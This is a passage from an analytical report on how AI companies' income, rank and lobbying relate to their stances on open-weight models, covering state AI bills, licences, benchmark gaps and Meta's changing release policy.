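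The bill was less harsh on open developers than some critics suggested. It required reasonable care, so a developer would not automatically have been liable for every misuse of a copy. The developer would also have had to be able to shut a model down, but late amendments limited this duty to copies under its control. Still, nobody knew how a court would judge the care taken by a company that published a model knowing that others could strip out its protections, and that uncertainty gave firms a reason not to publish.

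Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed the bill, as their sources of income would predict. Meta objected that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and so discourage open releases. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in the open-weight developer Mistral, campaigned against it on similar grounds.

The companies that sold access to closed models disagreed about the bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it. In a letter of August 21, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. The same day, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that, after amendments Anthropic had sought, the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI sold access to its Grok models, also supported the bill. Newsom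 vetoed it in September.

If the closed sellers had cared mainly about hampering open competitors, all of them should have liked the rule on derivatives, but the same bill would have imposed testing, audits and possible lawsuits on their own models. OpenAI and Google may have judged that those burdens outweighed any advantage over Meta. That would be consistent with self-interest, but it makes the theory much less useful for prediction, because an outsider would have to know how each firm weighed the bill's parts. It also does not explain why Anthropic, which earned its money in the same way as OpenAI and had far less of it, reached the opposite conclusion.

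California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It focuses on published safety plans and incident reports and has no comparable duty for modified copies. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI has since treated it as part of an acceptable national standard, as in Lehane's statement.

### The Massachusetts frontier bill

OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed in 2026. In April, Munis (2026) reported that they were backing opposing Illinois bills on what should happen after an AI catastrophe. In July, they endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier models.

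Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of the bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI followed on July 21 by endorsing a weaker version, probably the text that a Senate committee had produced five days earlier as part of a larger economic development bill.

The committee's text, published by the Massachusetts Legislature, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The text defines a catastrophe as a single incident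 that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The companies took different positions on an amendment that Senator Rush offered on July 23. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) requires a large developer to publish a detailed risk report at least every 180 days and to hire independent evaluators. The evaluators examine the developer's models at least every 120 days and can use its most capable ones, including models it has kept for internal use. They make their own assessment of the danger and state where they disagree with the developer's report. The Senate passed its version of the larger bill on July 24.

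| Provision | Committee text | With the July 23 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan for managing catastrophic risk | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment | Summary with each new frontier model | The same, plus a full report at least every 180 days |
| Audit of whether the developer follows the rules | None | Every year |
| Independent evaluation of the models | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors | At least every 120 days, with a public report |
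| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The same |

Axios wrote that the version OpenAI endorsed did not let the attorney general sue for penalties. The committee's text allows such lawsuits, so either OpenAI had endorsed an earlier draft or Axios was mistaken. The difference over independent evaluation is clear in either case.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI preferred the Illinois law, under which auditors check once a year whether a developer has followed its own safety rules. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work with US states, compared this to a yearly car inspection and said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few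 months.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. The amendment's text only partly supports this warning. It schedules evaluations by the calendar and does not require developers to wait for one before releasing a model. Ryan also notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. But preparing for outside evaluators three times a year would take up the time of the staff who know the models best, and a company might hold back a release to avoid an embarrassing report.

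Google also opposed the evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarizes The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all have had to pay for evaluations of models they sell, but only Anthropic supported the requirement.

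Anthropic may have had less to lose than its rivals. It already gives a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, so a legal requirement would force it to change less than them. A reputation for safety may also help it win business customers. But neither advantage comes from selling access to closed models, which OpenAI and Google also do. If commercial interest explains Anthropic's support, that interest is more specific to Anthropic than the one the theory describes.

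The bill does not treat open weights separately, but its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. Unlike SB 1047, it has no express duty to prevent harm from other people's modified copies. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model becomes a frontier developer only if the computing power they use themselves meets the bill's threshold. Incident reporting would be lighter in practice for an open developer, because a company cannot report incidents it never discovers on other people's machines.

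The evaluations, like the testing Amodei proposed, might burden open models more, because evaluators have to take a developer's safeguards into account. But the revenue threshold would exempt many smaller companies that publish weights, so the burden would fall mainly on firms of Meta's size.

Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the bill without any rules on frontier AI, and that negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a text by early December. The bill expires if they do not finish by January 5, 2027.

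### What lobbying filings record

Federal law requires organizations that employ registered lobbyists, and outside lobbying firms, to file a form called LD-2 every three months. The form lists the amount spent or earned (rounded to the nearest $10,000), the general subjects, the specific issues and bills, the lobbyists' names, and whether they contacted Congress or particular agencies.

Lobbying forms do not require companies to state which side they took. If Nvidia and a group that wanted to ban open models both lobbied on the same bill, their entries could be identical. A company may also describe its subject as loosely as "issues related to artificial intelligence", which could mean open weights, copyright or the price of electricity.

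The form also omits some of the most informative activity. Replies to public requests for comments, like those NTIA and the White House received, generally do not count as lobbying contacts, and neither does a meeting with a Massachusetts state senator. A company's spending total normally includes what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' filings to it counts the money twice. Some companies, but not all, calculate their totals using a definition from tax law that can include state lobbying and appeals to the public.

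Neither 2026 lobbying totals for the main firms nor a list of the filings that name open-weight or open-source AI is available for this comparison. Totals alone would be a poor measure of lobbying on AI, because the share of lobbying that concerns AI varies widely between firms. Meta reported about $24.4 million in federal lobbying for 2024, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied only on bills related to AI that year, while such bills made up about a quarter of the lobbying by Meta, Microsoft and Google and less than a tenth of Amazon's.

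If a quarter of Meta's lobbying money went to AI, that would be about $6 million, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic spent together. This estimate is rough because the share comes from counting bills, and some bills take much more effort than others. Even so, it makes it doubtful that closed developers had more money behind them in Washington at the time.

The filings also show that a signature can reveal little about a company's priorities. Palantir was among the first companies to sign the July 2026 letter, but in 2024 it lobbied on no AI-related bills and concentrated on defence and foreign policy. Its priorities may have changed since then. A company like this could sincerely support open weights in public and still consider them much less important than the issues it pays lobbyists to pursue.

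### The private warnings of July 2026

News reports sometimes include information missing from the filings. On July 22, 2026, two days before the industry letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. It also reported that critics saw the warnings as an attempt to use safety rules to benefit the largest companies.

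OpenAI did not deny giving the warnings. Its spokesperson called open source part of "democratizing access", but within the national framework the company wanted for evaluating models. OpenAI did not explain how such a framework would treat a model whose weights were about to become public, such as whether it would only require tests or would let officials stop the release.

Both companies also warned about distillation. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his office regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models told Axios that this view could lead to restrictions on open weights even if no law mentions them. A cloud provider that could not check how a model was trained might refuse to host it after an accusation of theft. A developer that had copied nothing would then have to prove it. Closed developers would gain from such caution whether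 or not the accusation was true, though they also have a legitimate complaint if a competitor has copied their work.

The report is limited as evidence because it does not identify the meetings or specify what the companies asked officials to do. Its headline, "OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models", overstates the facts in the article, since warning about a risk is different from asking for a ban. Its sources may also be biased, because people who disagree with a company have more reason than its supporters to tell reporters about its private lobbying.

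Anthropic's private and public accounts match, since Amodei raised the same concern about losing control of open models in his statement five days later. OpenAI's emphasis differed. It warned officials about the dangers of open models, and within days its name was on a public letter about their benefits. The letter's signatories also acknowledged risks, so the two positions don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the letter would have misjudged what OpenAI was stressing in Washington.

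### Whether formal positions follow income more closely

On open weights, the business-model theory fits firms' detailed statements modestly better than their general ones. The theory's clearest failure in July 2026 was OpenAI's signature, but OpenAI's more detailed statements mostly fit the theory. The company emphasized the advantages of APIs in 2024, proposed bans on some Chinese models in 2025, and warned officials about open models in 2026. Meta's detailed submission also fits better than its slogans, because it reserved the right to stop publishing when doing so no longer made business sense.

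Much of the difference is probably because signing the letter took little effort. When a company answers a specific question about thresholds or liability, its lawyers and policy staff have to consider how each answer would affect the business, and officials may act on what it says. A detailed submission is therefore more likely to show a commercial interest, although it is also where a company with a real safety concern would explain it properly.

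Income predicts much less about firms' positions on rules for a developer's own conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic sell nearly the same thing to many of the same customers, but they took opposite sides in California in 2024 and again in Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026. Google, whose income is far more varied, sided with OpenAI in two of those disputes, so income alone gave no good basis for predicting that Anthropic would be the one to differ.

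Nvidia would be the best test of the theory at the other end of the scale, because the theory makes a definite prediction about it. Nvidia's public campaign for open models fits that prediction closely. But its lobbying filings cannot show whether it lobbies as hard in private for open models as it does on chip exports, where rule changes directly affect its sales.

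## What firms release: a comparison across companies

A release is stronger evidence of what a firm wants than a signature or a lobbying form, but publishing a model is expensive for a firm that was earning money from it and almost free for other firms.

### Thirteen firms in late 2026

The scores in the table come from version 5 of the general capability index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on October 27. This version is harder than earlier ones, so its scores are not comparable with the June figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K2.6. As of October 27, no model with published weights scored above 32. Google's best closed model scored 50, so its best open model trailed it by at least 18 points. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. The entries for Microsoft, IBM, xAI, and the open models of Google and OpenAI are the oldest, dating from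 2024 and 2025.

| Firm | Main income | Best model (score) | Best open-weight model | Release gap | Licence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron 3 Ultra | The same | None | Few |
| IBM | Business software, consulting | Granite 4.0 | The same | None | Few (Apache 2.0) |
| Amazon | Cloud, by profit | Ergo | The same | None | Larger firms need a separate agreement to sell access |
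| Google | Advertising, cloud, Gemini | Gemini 4 Argon (50) | Gemma 3 | At least 18 points | Forbids listed harmful uses |
| Microsoft | Cloud, software | MAI series | Phi-4 | Unclear | Few (MIT) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Satellite internet, launches, computing rental | Latest Grok | Grok 2.5 | At least two generations | Forbids training other general-purpose models |
| Meta | Advertising | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open | Unclear | – |
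| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | Top Qwen model, on its own cloud | Other Qwen models | Unclear | Seeks a revenue share from major users |
| OpenAI | Access to models | GPT-6 Astra (57) | gpt-oss-120b | At least 25 points | Few (Apache 2.0) |
| Anthropic | Access to models | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | None | No open model | – |
| Mistral | Access to models | Mistral Large 4 | The same | None | Few for Large 3 (Apache 2.0) |
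| DeepSeek | Access to models | V4.1 Flash (32) | The same | None | Few for R1 (MIT) |
| Moonshot | Access to models | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | The same | None | For K3, larger firms need a separate agreement to sell access |

Nine of these firms signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights. Five of them (Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI) keep their best model closed.

### What the gaps and licences protect

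Google publishes models too small to replace the ones it sells. The largest version of Gemma 3 has 27 billion weights, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and runs on a single powerful chip. A programmer who wants a model for a laptop probably wouldn't pay for the best version of Gemini anyway, so Google gains users and goodwill from Gemma and keeps most of its Gemini income.

Publishing an old model has a similar effect. In August 2025, when xAI was already selling Grok 4, it released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024. Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and by July 2026 SpaceX had again announced plans to publish Grok's weights. The Grok 2.5 licence forbids using the model to train other general-purpose models, which mainly restricts xAI's competitors.

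The theory of rank predicted that a leader might release the weights of a model about as good as the best open model, but not a better one. Google and OpenAI fit that prediction. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model, although releasing an old one would now lose it few customers. Its income can explain why it keeps Opus closed, but not why it has also held back every older and smaller model.

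A model's licence often reveals more about a firm's position on open weights than the decision to publish does. In 2025, Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence keeps a similar rule and adds a much more important one. Any company that sells access to language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in a year, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. A company that uses K3 only internally needs no agreement, however large it is.

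Amazon adopted nearly the same rule for Ergo, the model it released on December 1, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), anyone may run, modify and share Ergo for free, but a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs Amazon's agreement to offer it as a service. Almost every sizable cloud provider exceeds that amount. The two rules protect Moonshot's income from its model and Amazon's income from its cloud against companies that would host the models and keep the revenue. K3 and Ergo would count as "Weights Available" rather than "Open Weights" under the G7 ministers' definition.

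Nvidia and IBM have little need for a rule like this. Nvidia can sell chips to whichever company hosts Nemotron, and IBM can sell software and advice to a customer that runs Granite on another company's cloud.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed developer can charge a premium as long as customers have no free model of the same quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that lasts. For each open model, it counts the time from the first day customers could use a closed model that scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from a second Artificial Analysis scale, designed for comparing models over time.

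| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag did not shrink steadily across these releases. It also grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better model, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3. That day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

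Open models may be further behind closed ones than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without improving its other work as much.

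On October 23, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version of the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Four days later it was 12 points behind on version 5, where tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. Version 5 also has more scientific research tasks, so the private material may not explain all of the wider gap. On one set of those tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work through a computer's command line.

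A company that wants routine programming done may have a free alternative within weeks, while a research laboratory may have to wait most of a year. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation and that closed developers will lead where they can train on feedback from their own users. A developer that publishes its weights gets help from outsiders, as in Habibi's analysis, but sees much less of that feedback when the model runs on other people's machines.

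Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. That would lengthen the technical lag, but it matters less for prices, because customers cannot buy an unreleased model.

### Moonshot's published flagship

Moonshot is the clearest exception to the prediction from rank. It sells access to models, and in late October K3.1 Pro scored 14 points above the best model with public weights, so the prediction was that Moonshot would keep it closed. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it published them. It had done the same in July with K3, which was also the best open model when it appeared.

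Moonshot releases the weights of its models for free and also sells access to the models through an API. Willison lists the API price of K3.1 Pro as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that providers count to measure use.) *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, reports that these prices were 33% lower than K3's, which implies that K3 cost about $3 and $15.

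Customers pay because K3 is very hard to run. It uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, but the machines running it have to keep all 2.8 trillion ready, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, an August 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites analysts who expect few customers to run K3 on their own equipment. Most users will need a host, and the licence lets Moonshot charge the hosts.

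Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to Reuters' sources. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to audit token counts. If a cloud charged $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would receive up to $4.50 and pay nothing for computing. Through its own API, it would receive the full $15 but have to supply the chips. For a customer that Moonshot could serve itself, the royalty would earn it more only if running the model costs more than $10.50 per million tokens. But Moonshot was short of computing power, and much of the royalty would therefore come from customers it could not have served.

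A shortage of chips explains why Moonshot wants other companies to host its models, but not why it lets everyone download them. Anthropic also reaches many customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without releasing its models' weights.

Interconnected, a technology newsletter, offers two further explanations, publicity and trust. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and attracted so little interest that it decided to publish later ones, which programmers in the United States gradually discovered. Moonshot's case offers a rare before-and-after comparison within one firm, though the later models were also better. On trust, some companies will not send confidential data to a Chinese supplier but may be willing to run its model on machines they control.

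National policy probably contributes too. China's State Council encouraged open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, and American export controls add to the shortage of chips. But if Moonshot published mainly to spread Chinese technology, it would have little reason to make foreign hosts negotiate a contract. The contract also exposes Moonshot to American law. Interconnected explains that sanctions could clearly cover a business agreement with the company, but it is unclear whether US courts would let the government prohibit a simple download. Moonshot appears to have accepted that risk to earn revenue.

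### DeepSeek and Mistral

DeepSeek's recent releases fit the theory of rank. In October, V4.1 Flash tied for first among models with public weights, but it was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and no better than Z.ai's free GLM-5.3, so DeepSeek could not have charged much extra for it.

R1 is harder to explain this way, because in January 2025 it was well ahead of other open models. DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which lets any cloud provider host the model without paying DeepSeek. The hedge fund High-Flyer had financed the company, so DeepSeek was under less pressure than most developers to earn money from its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that he saw open source as more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and that it helped attract talented people. Attracting engineers also has commercial value, but DeepSeek left other companies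 the kind of hosting income that Moonshot later tried to collect.

Mistral became more open as it fell behind. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, then one of the best models in the world, as a closed product. That July it published the weights of Large 2 but required businesses to buy a licence. In December 2025 it published Large 3 under Apache 2.0, with no such requirement. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in October 2026. But it scored 38 on the old version of the index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Mistral sold access to models throughout, so its change in rank explains its growing openness better than its type of income does.

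Many European companies and public bodies want an AI supplier that neither the US nor the Chinese government can cut off. Mistral can meet that demand without publishing its model weights. In 2025, it let business customers run its Medium 3 model on their own machines but did not release the weights publicly. Customers' fear of being cut off gives a firm a reason to share weights with those who pay, but it doesn't explain why a firm would release them to everyone.

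Chinese policy and American chip controls cannot explain Mistral's decisions. The EU's lighter documentation requirements for open-source models might have influenced them somewhat, but that exemption does not cover models the law classifies as posing systemic risk, which probably include Mistral's largest.

### Nvidia and the clouds

Nvidia publishes the weights of its best model, as its income from chips would predict. Nemotron 3 Ultra was the leading American open-weight model in June, but it came last of 13 models on all 12 tests in the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo in December. Amazon ran many of those tests itself, though Nemotron also came last on the two for which every score came from an independent leaderboard. Because Nvidia makes its money from chips, losing that lead does little harm to its business.

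IBM is in a similar position. Its Granite 4.0 is a family of fairly small models, one of which ranked among the fastest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July. IBM sells software and consulting to go with these models, much as it did with Linux.

Cloud providers can earn money from open models without publishing any. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (December 2025) announced that Amazon's customers could use Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3, among others. Amazon could charge for running these models without having paid to train them. At the time it kept its own Nova models closed.

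A year later Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, which has 1.1 trillion weights (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). Ergo also appears to be Amazon's best model of any kind. Amazon said it released Ergo because some customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) adds that they particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider.

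Amazon's sources of income had not clearly predicted whether it would release its own models' weights, because competitors could host whatever it released. Ergo's licence largely removes that problem, since Microsoft and Google cannot sell the model without Amazon's consent. Customers can download Ergo and run it anywhere, but may still rent it from Amazon for the speed. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a special mode on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 in the standard service.

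Ergo's standing against rival models also helps explain Amazon's decision to publish it. Amazon had gone a year without a new Nova model. In Amazon's main software engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Ergo did better than K3.1 Pro on the three tests that Amazon designed but worse on eight of the nine public ones. Few customers would have paid a premium for Ergo as a closed model, so Amazon gave up little by publishing it.

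Google has more to lose because it sells Gemini through subscriptions and an API. In October, Gemini 4 Argon was 18 points ahead of the best model with public weights, but its lead shrank to four points when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. If the theory of rank is right, a lead that small should make Google more willing to publish a large model. If free models match Gemini and Google stays just as closed, the theory will have failed for one of the firms it should fit best.

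Microsoft has published small Phi models under the MIT licence, but it launched its first large in-house language model, MAI-1-preview, as a closed model in August 2025. It has no obvious reason to publish a model stronger than Phi unless it wants to depend less on OpenAI.

### What thirteen firms can show

A firm's main source of income is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether it publishes its best model. Three of the five firms that mainly sell access to models publish their best one, compared with only three of the other eight (Nvidia, IBM and Amazon). The simple theory predicts that firms selling access would be the least willing to publish.

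Rank is a somewhat better predictor of whether a firm publishes its best model. The three firms with the highest scores, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all keep their best models closed, while six of the other ten publish theirs. But if the seven closed firms had been picked at random from the thirteen, they would have included all of the top three about 12% of the time. A single release can also change the count. Amazon would have counted as closed in November, when its business was the same as it is now.

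Counting firms also gives every release equal weight. Moonshot put far more of its income at risk by publishing K3.1 Pro than Nvidia did by publishing Nemotron, so Moonshot's decision is stronger evidence against the theory. The model's licence and Moonshot's shortage of chips reduce the amount at risk, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

The possible causes also overlap too much for thirteen cases to separate them. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, lead the field and can buy the best chips, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese, trail the leaders and cannot freely buy those chips. Nationality, rank or chip access could each explain why the two pairs differ. Mistral and Amazon help to separate these causes because neither is Chinese or subject to the chip controls, and both published their best models while they were behind. This favours rank over nationality as an explanation,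 but the evidence comes from only two cases.

The comparison disproves some simple rules, such as that firms selling access never publish their best models, or that only Chinese firms publish strong ones. It cannot show what Anthropic would do if it fell to fifth place, or what Moonshot would do if it had enough chips to serve all its customers. Firms whose rank or income has changed provide better evidence on such questions.

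## Firms that changed course: Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba

The history of a single firm can show whether its position on open weights changes while its business stays nearly constant, which a comparison between firms cannot do. Meta is the most useful case because it reversed its policy twice while advertising paid for almost everything it did. It kept its main language model closed in April 2026 and returned to open weights that August. OpenAI and Alibaba have also changed what they publish, mostly without changing what they sell.

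### Why Meta published Llama

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for businesses as well, and a year later it released Llama 3.1 405B, which came close to the best closed models of the time.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave business reasons for releasing Llama's weights in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also argued that Meta would benefit if outsiders made Llama cheaper to run.

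He also made a safety argument. TIME reported that he expected companies and governments with a lot of computing power to use their own AI to stop less powerful people from misusing open models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably adapt models like Llama to hold on to power.

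Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* required a company to get Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. Few companies are that large, and several of them compete with Meta. Meta also seems to have earned some money from access to Llama. *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (Adebayo, 2025) describes a filing by the plaintiffs' lawyers in a copyright lawsuit against Meta, which revealed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with companies that hosted Llama. The sums were probably tiny compared with Meta's advertising income, so Zuckerberg's argument was still roughly right.

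### The closed Muse Spark

Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it appeared in April 2025. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular ranking, and the version it published placed much lower. Meta also postponed the largest model in the family. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

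In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of more powerful AI (Fortune, 2025). A year earlier, he had called open source necessary for a good future. However, he had never promised to publish everything, and Meta had told the US government in 2024 that publishing might stop making business sense.

The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. Outsiders could use it in Meta's app but could not download it, and Meta offered an API only to selected users (Willison, 2026, *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark*). Meta had let at least some outsiders download every main Llama model it launched. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called Muse Spark Meta's first AI model without open weights, which overstates the change because Meta had already held back specialized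 models such as the voice generator Audiobox.

Independent tests showed Muse Spark closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model led on some medical and image tests but fell short in coding and agent work. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, so Meta had not renounced open weights even then.

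On July 9 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened the API to paying customers. This was the first time it had sold access to its models directly, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Zuckerberg could no longer say that publishing a model's weights would not affect Meta's revenue.

### The August essay

A month later Meta announced its return to open weights. In Meta's August 10 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that no single superintelligence could serve everybody because people have conflicting values, so he wanted safety to come from a balance of power, with many people and companies using capable AI to check one another. He argued that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases unfairly, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He made the same argument about hacking.

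PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, objected that Zuckerberg's essay skips the case in between, where everyone has some access but a few people have far more computing power. That case seems the most likely, since Zuckerberg planned to auction extra computing power. Amodei's objection about biology, where defences are slow to build, also applies to Zuckerberg's argument. Zuckerberg acknowledged the biological risk but wrote that there was little precedent for judging its size, and that Meta should adjust if harmful examples appeared.

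Zuckerberg's essay said it was most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This did not commit Meta to publishing its best models, because a company can share a closed model by selling access to it. He promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that the new group was operating. He also opposed limits on foreign open models and on distillation.

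Zuckerberg's later essay dropped the business argument he had made in 2024. PPC Land found that the essay's 6,542 words did not include "advertising", "subscription" or "profit". In 2024 he had pointed out that Meta's sources of income gave it a good reason to publish model weights. By August 2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Spark, and he defended openness entirely on other grounds. His safety argument had changed much less. In both essays he expected defenders with more computing power to keep attackers in check, though Meta had closed its main model in between.

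Meta published a small model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta would publish the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, but Meta took more than nine weeks to publish it.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

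By the time Meta kept that promise, it had a better model to sell, Muse Wonder, which it launched on October 12 with a more powerful variant, Muse Wonder Full. Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, links the launch to Meta's effort to earn income from subscriptions as well as advertising. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

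Three days after that launch, Meta published Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the company trained this version further to resist misuse because people would run it without the filters on Meta's own services. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the company's internal safety thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report will follow.

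The licence treats companies that host the model differently from those that only use it. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that any company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once it passes $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. In its announcement, Meta says only that the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The reported rule closely resembles Moonshot's for Kimi K3 and Amazon's for Ergo.

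| | Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest version | 90 billion weights | 30 billion | 816 billion |
| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at release | Nobody | Hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Required label | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |

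The Llama rule mainly affected companies with huge consumer applications, which compete with Meta for users and advertisers. A cloud provider with $30 million in revenue can host Llama 3.2 without a separate licence but needs an agreement to host Muse Spark Open. The Muse Spark Open rule protects Meta's income from selling access to its models, income it had barely started to earn when it wrote the Llama licences.

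Meta chose the two 2026 licences about two months apart, which makes them an unusually clean comparison. It gave away the small model on almost unrestricted terms, which Willison welcomed in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) as an improvement on the old Llama licences. But it kept control of hosting for the large model, which customers might otherwise have paid Meta to use.

### What moved Meta

Advertising cannot explain the reversals, since it was Meta's main source of income before and after each one. It brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land.

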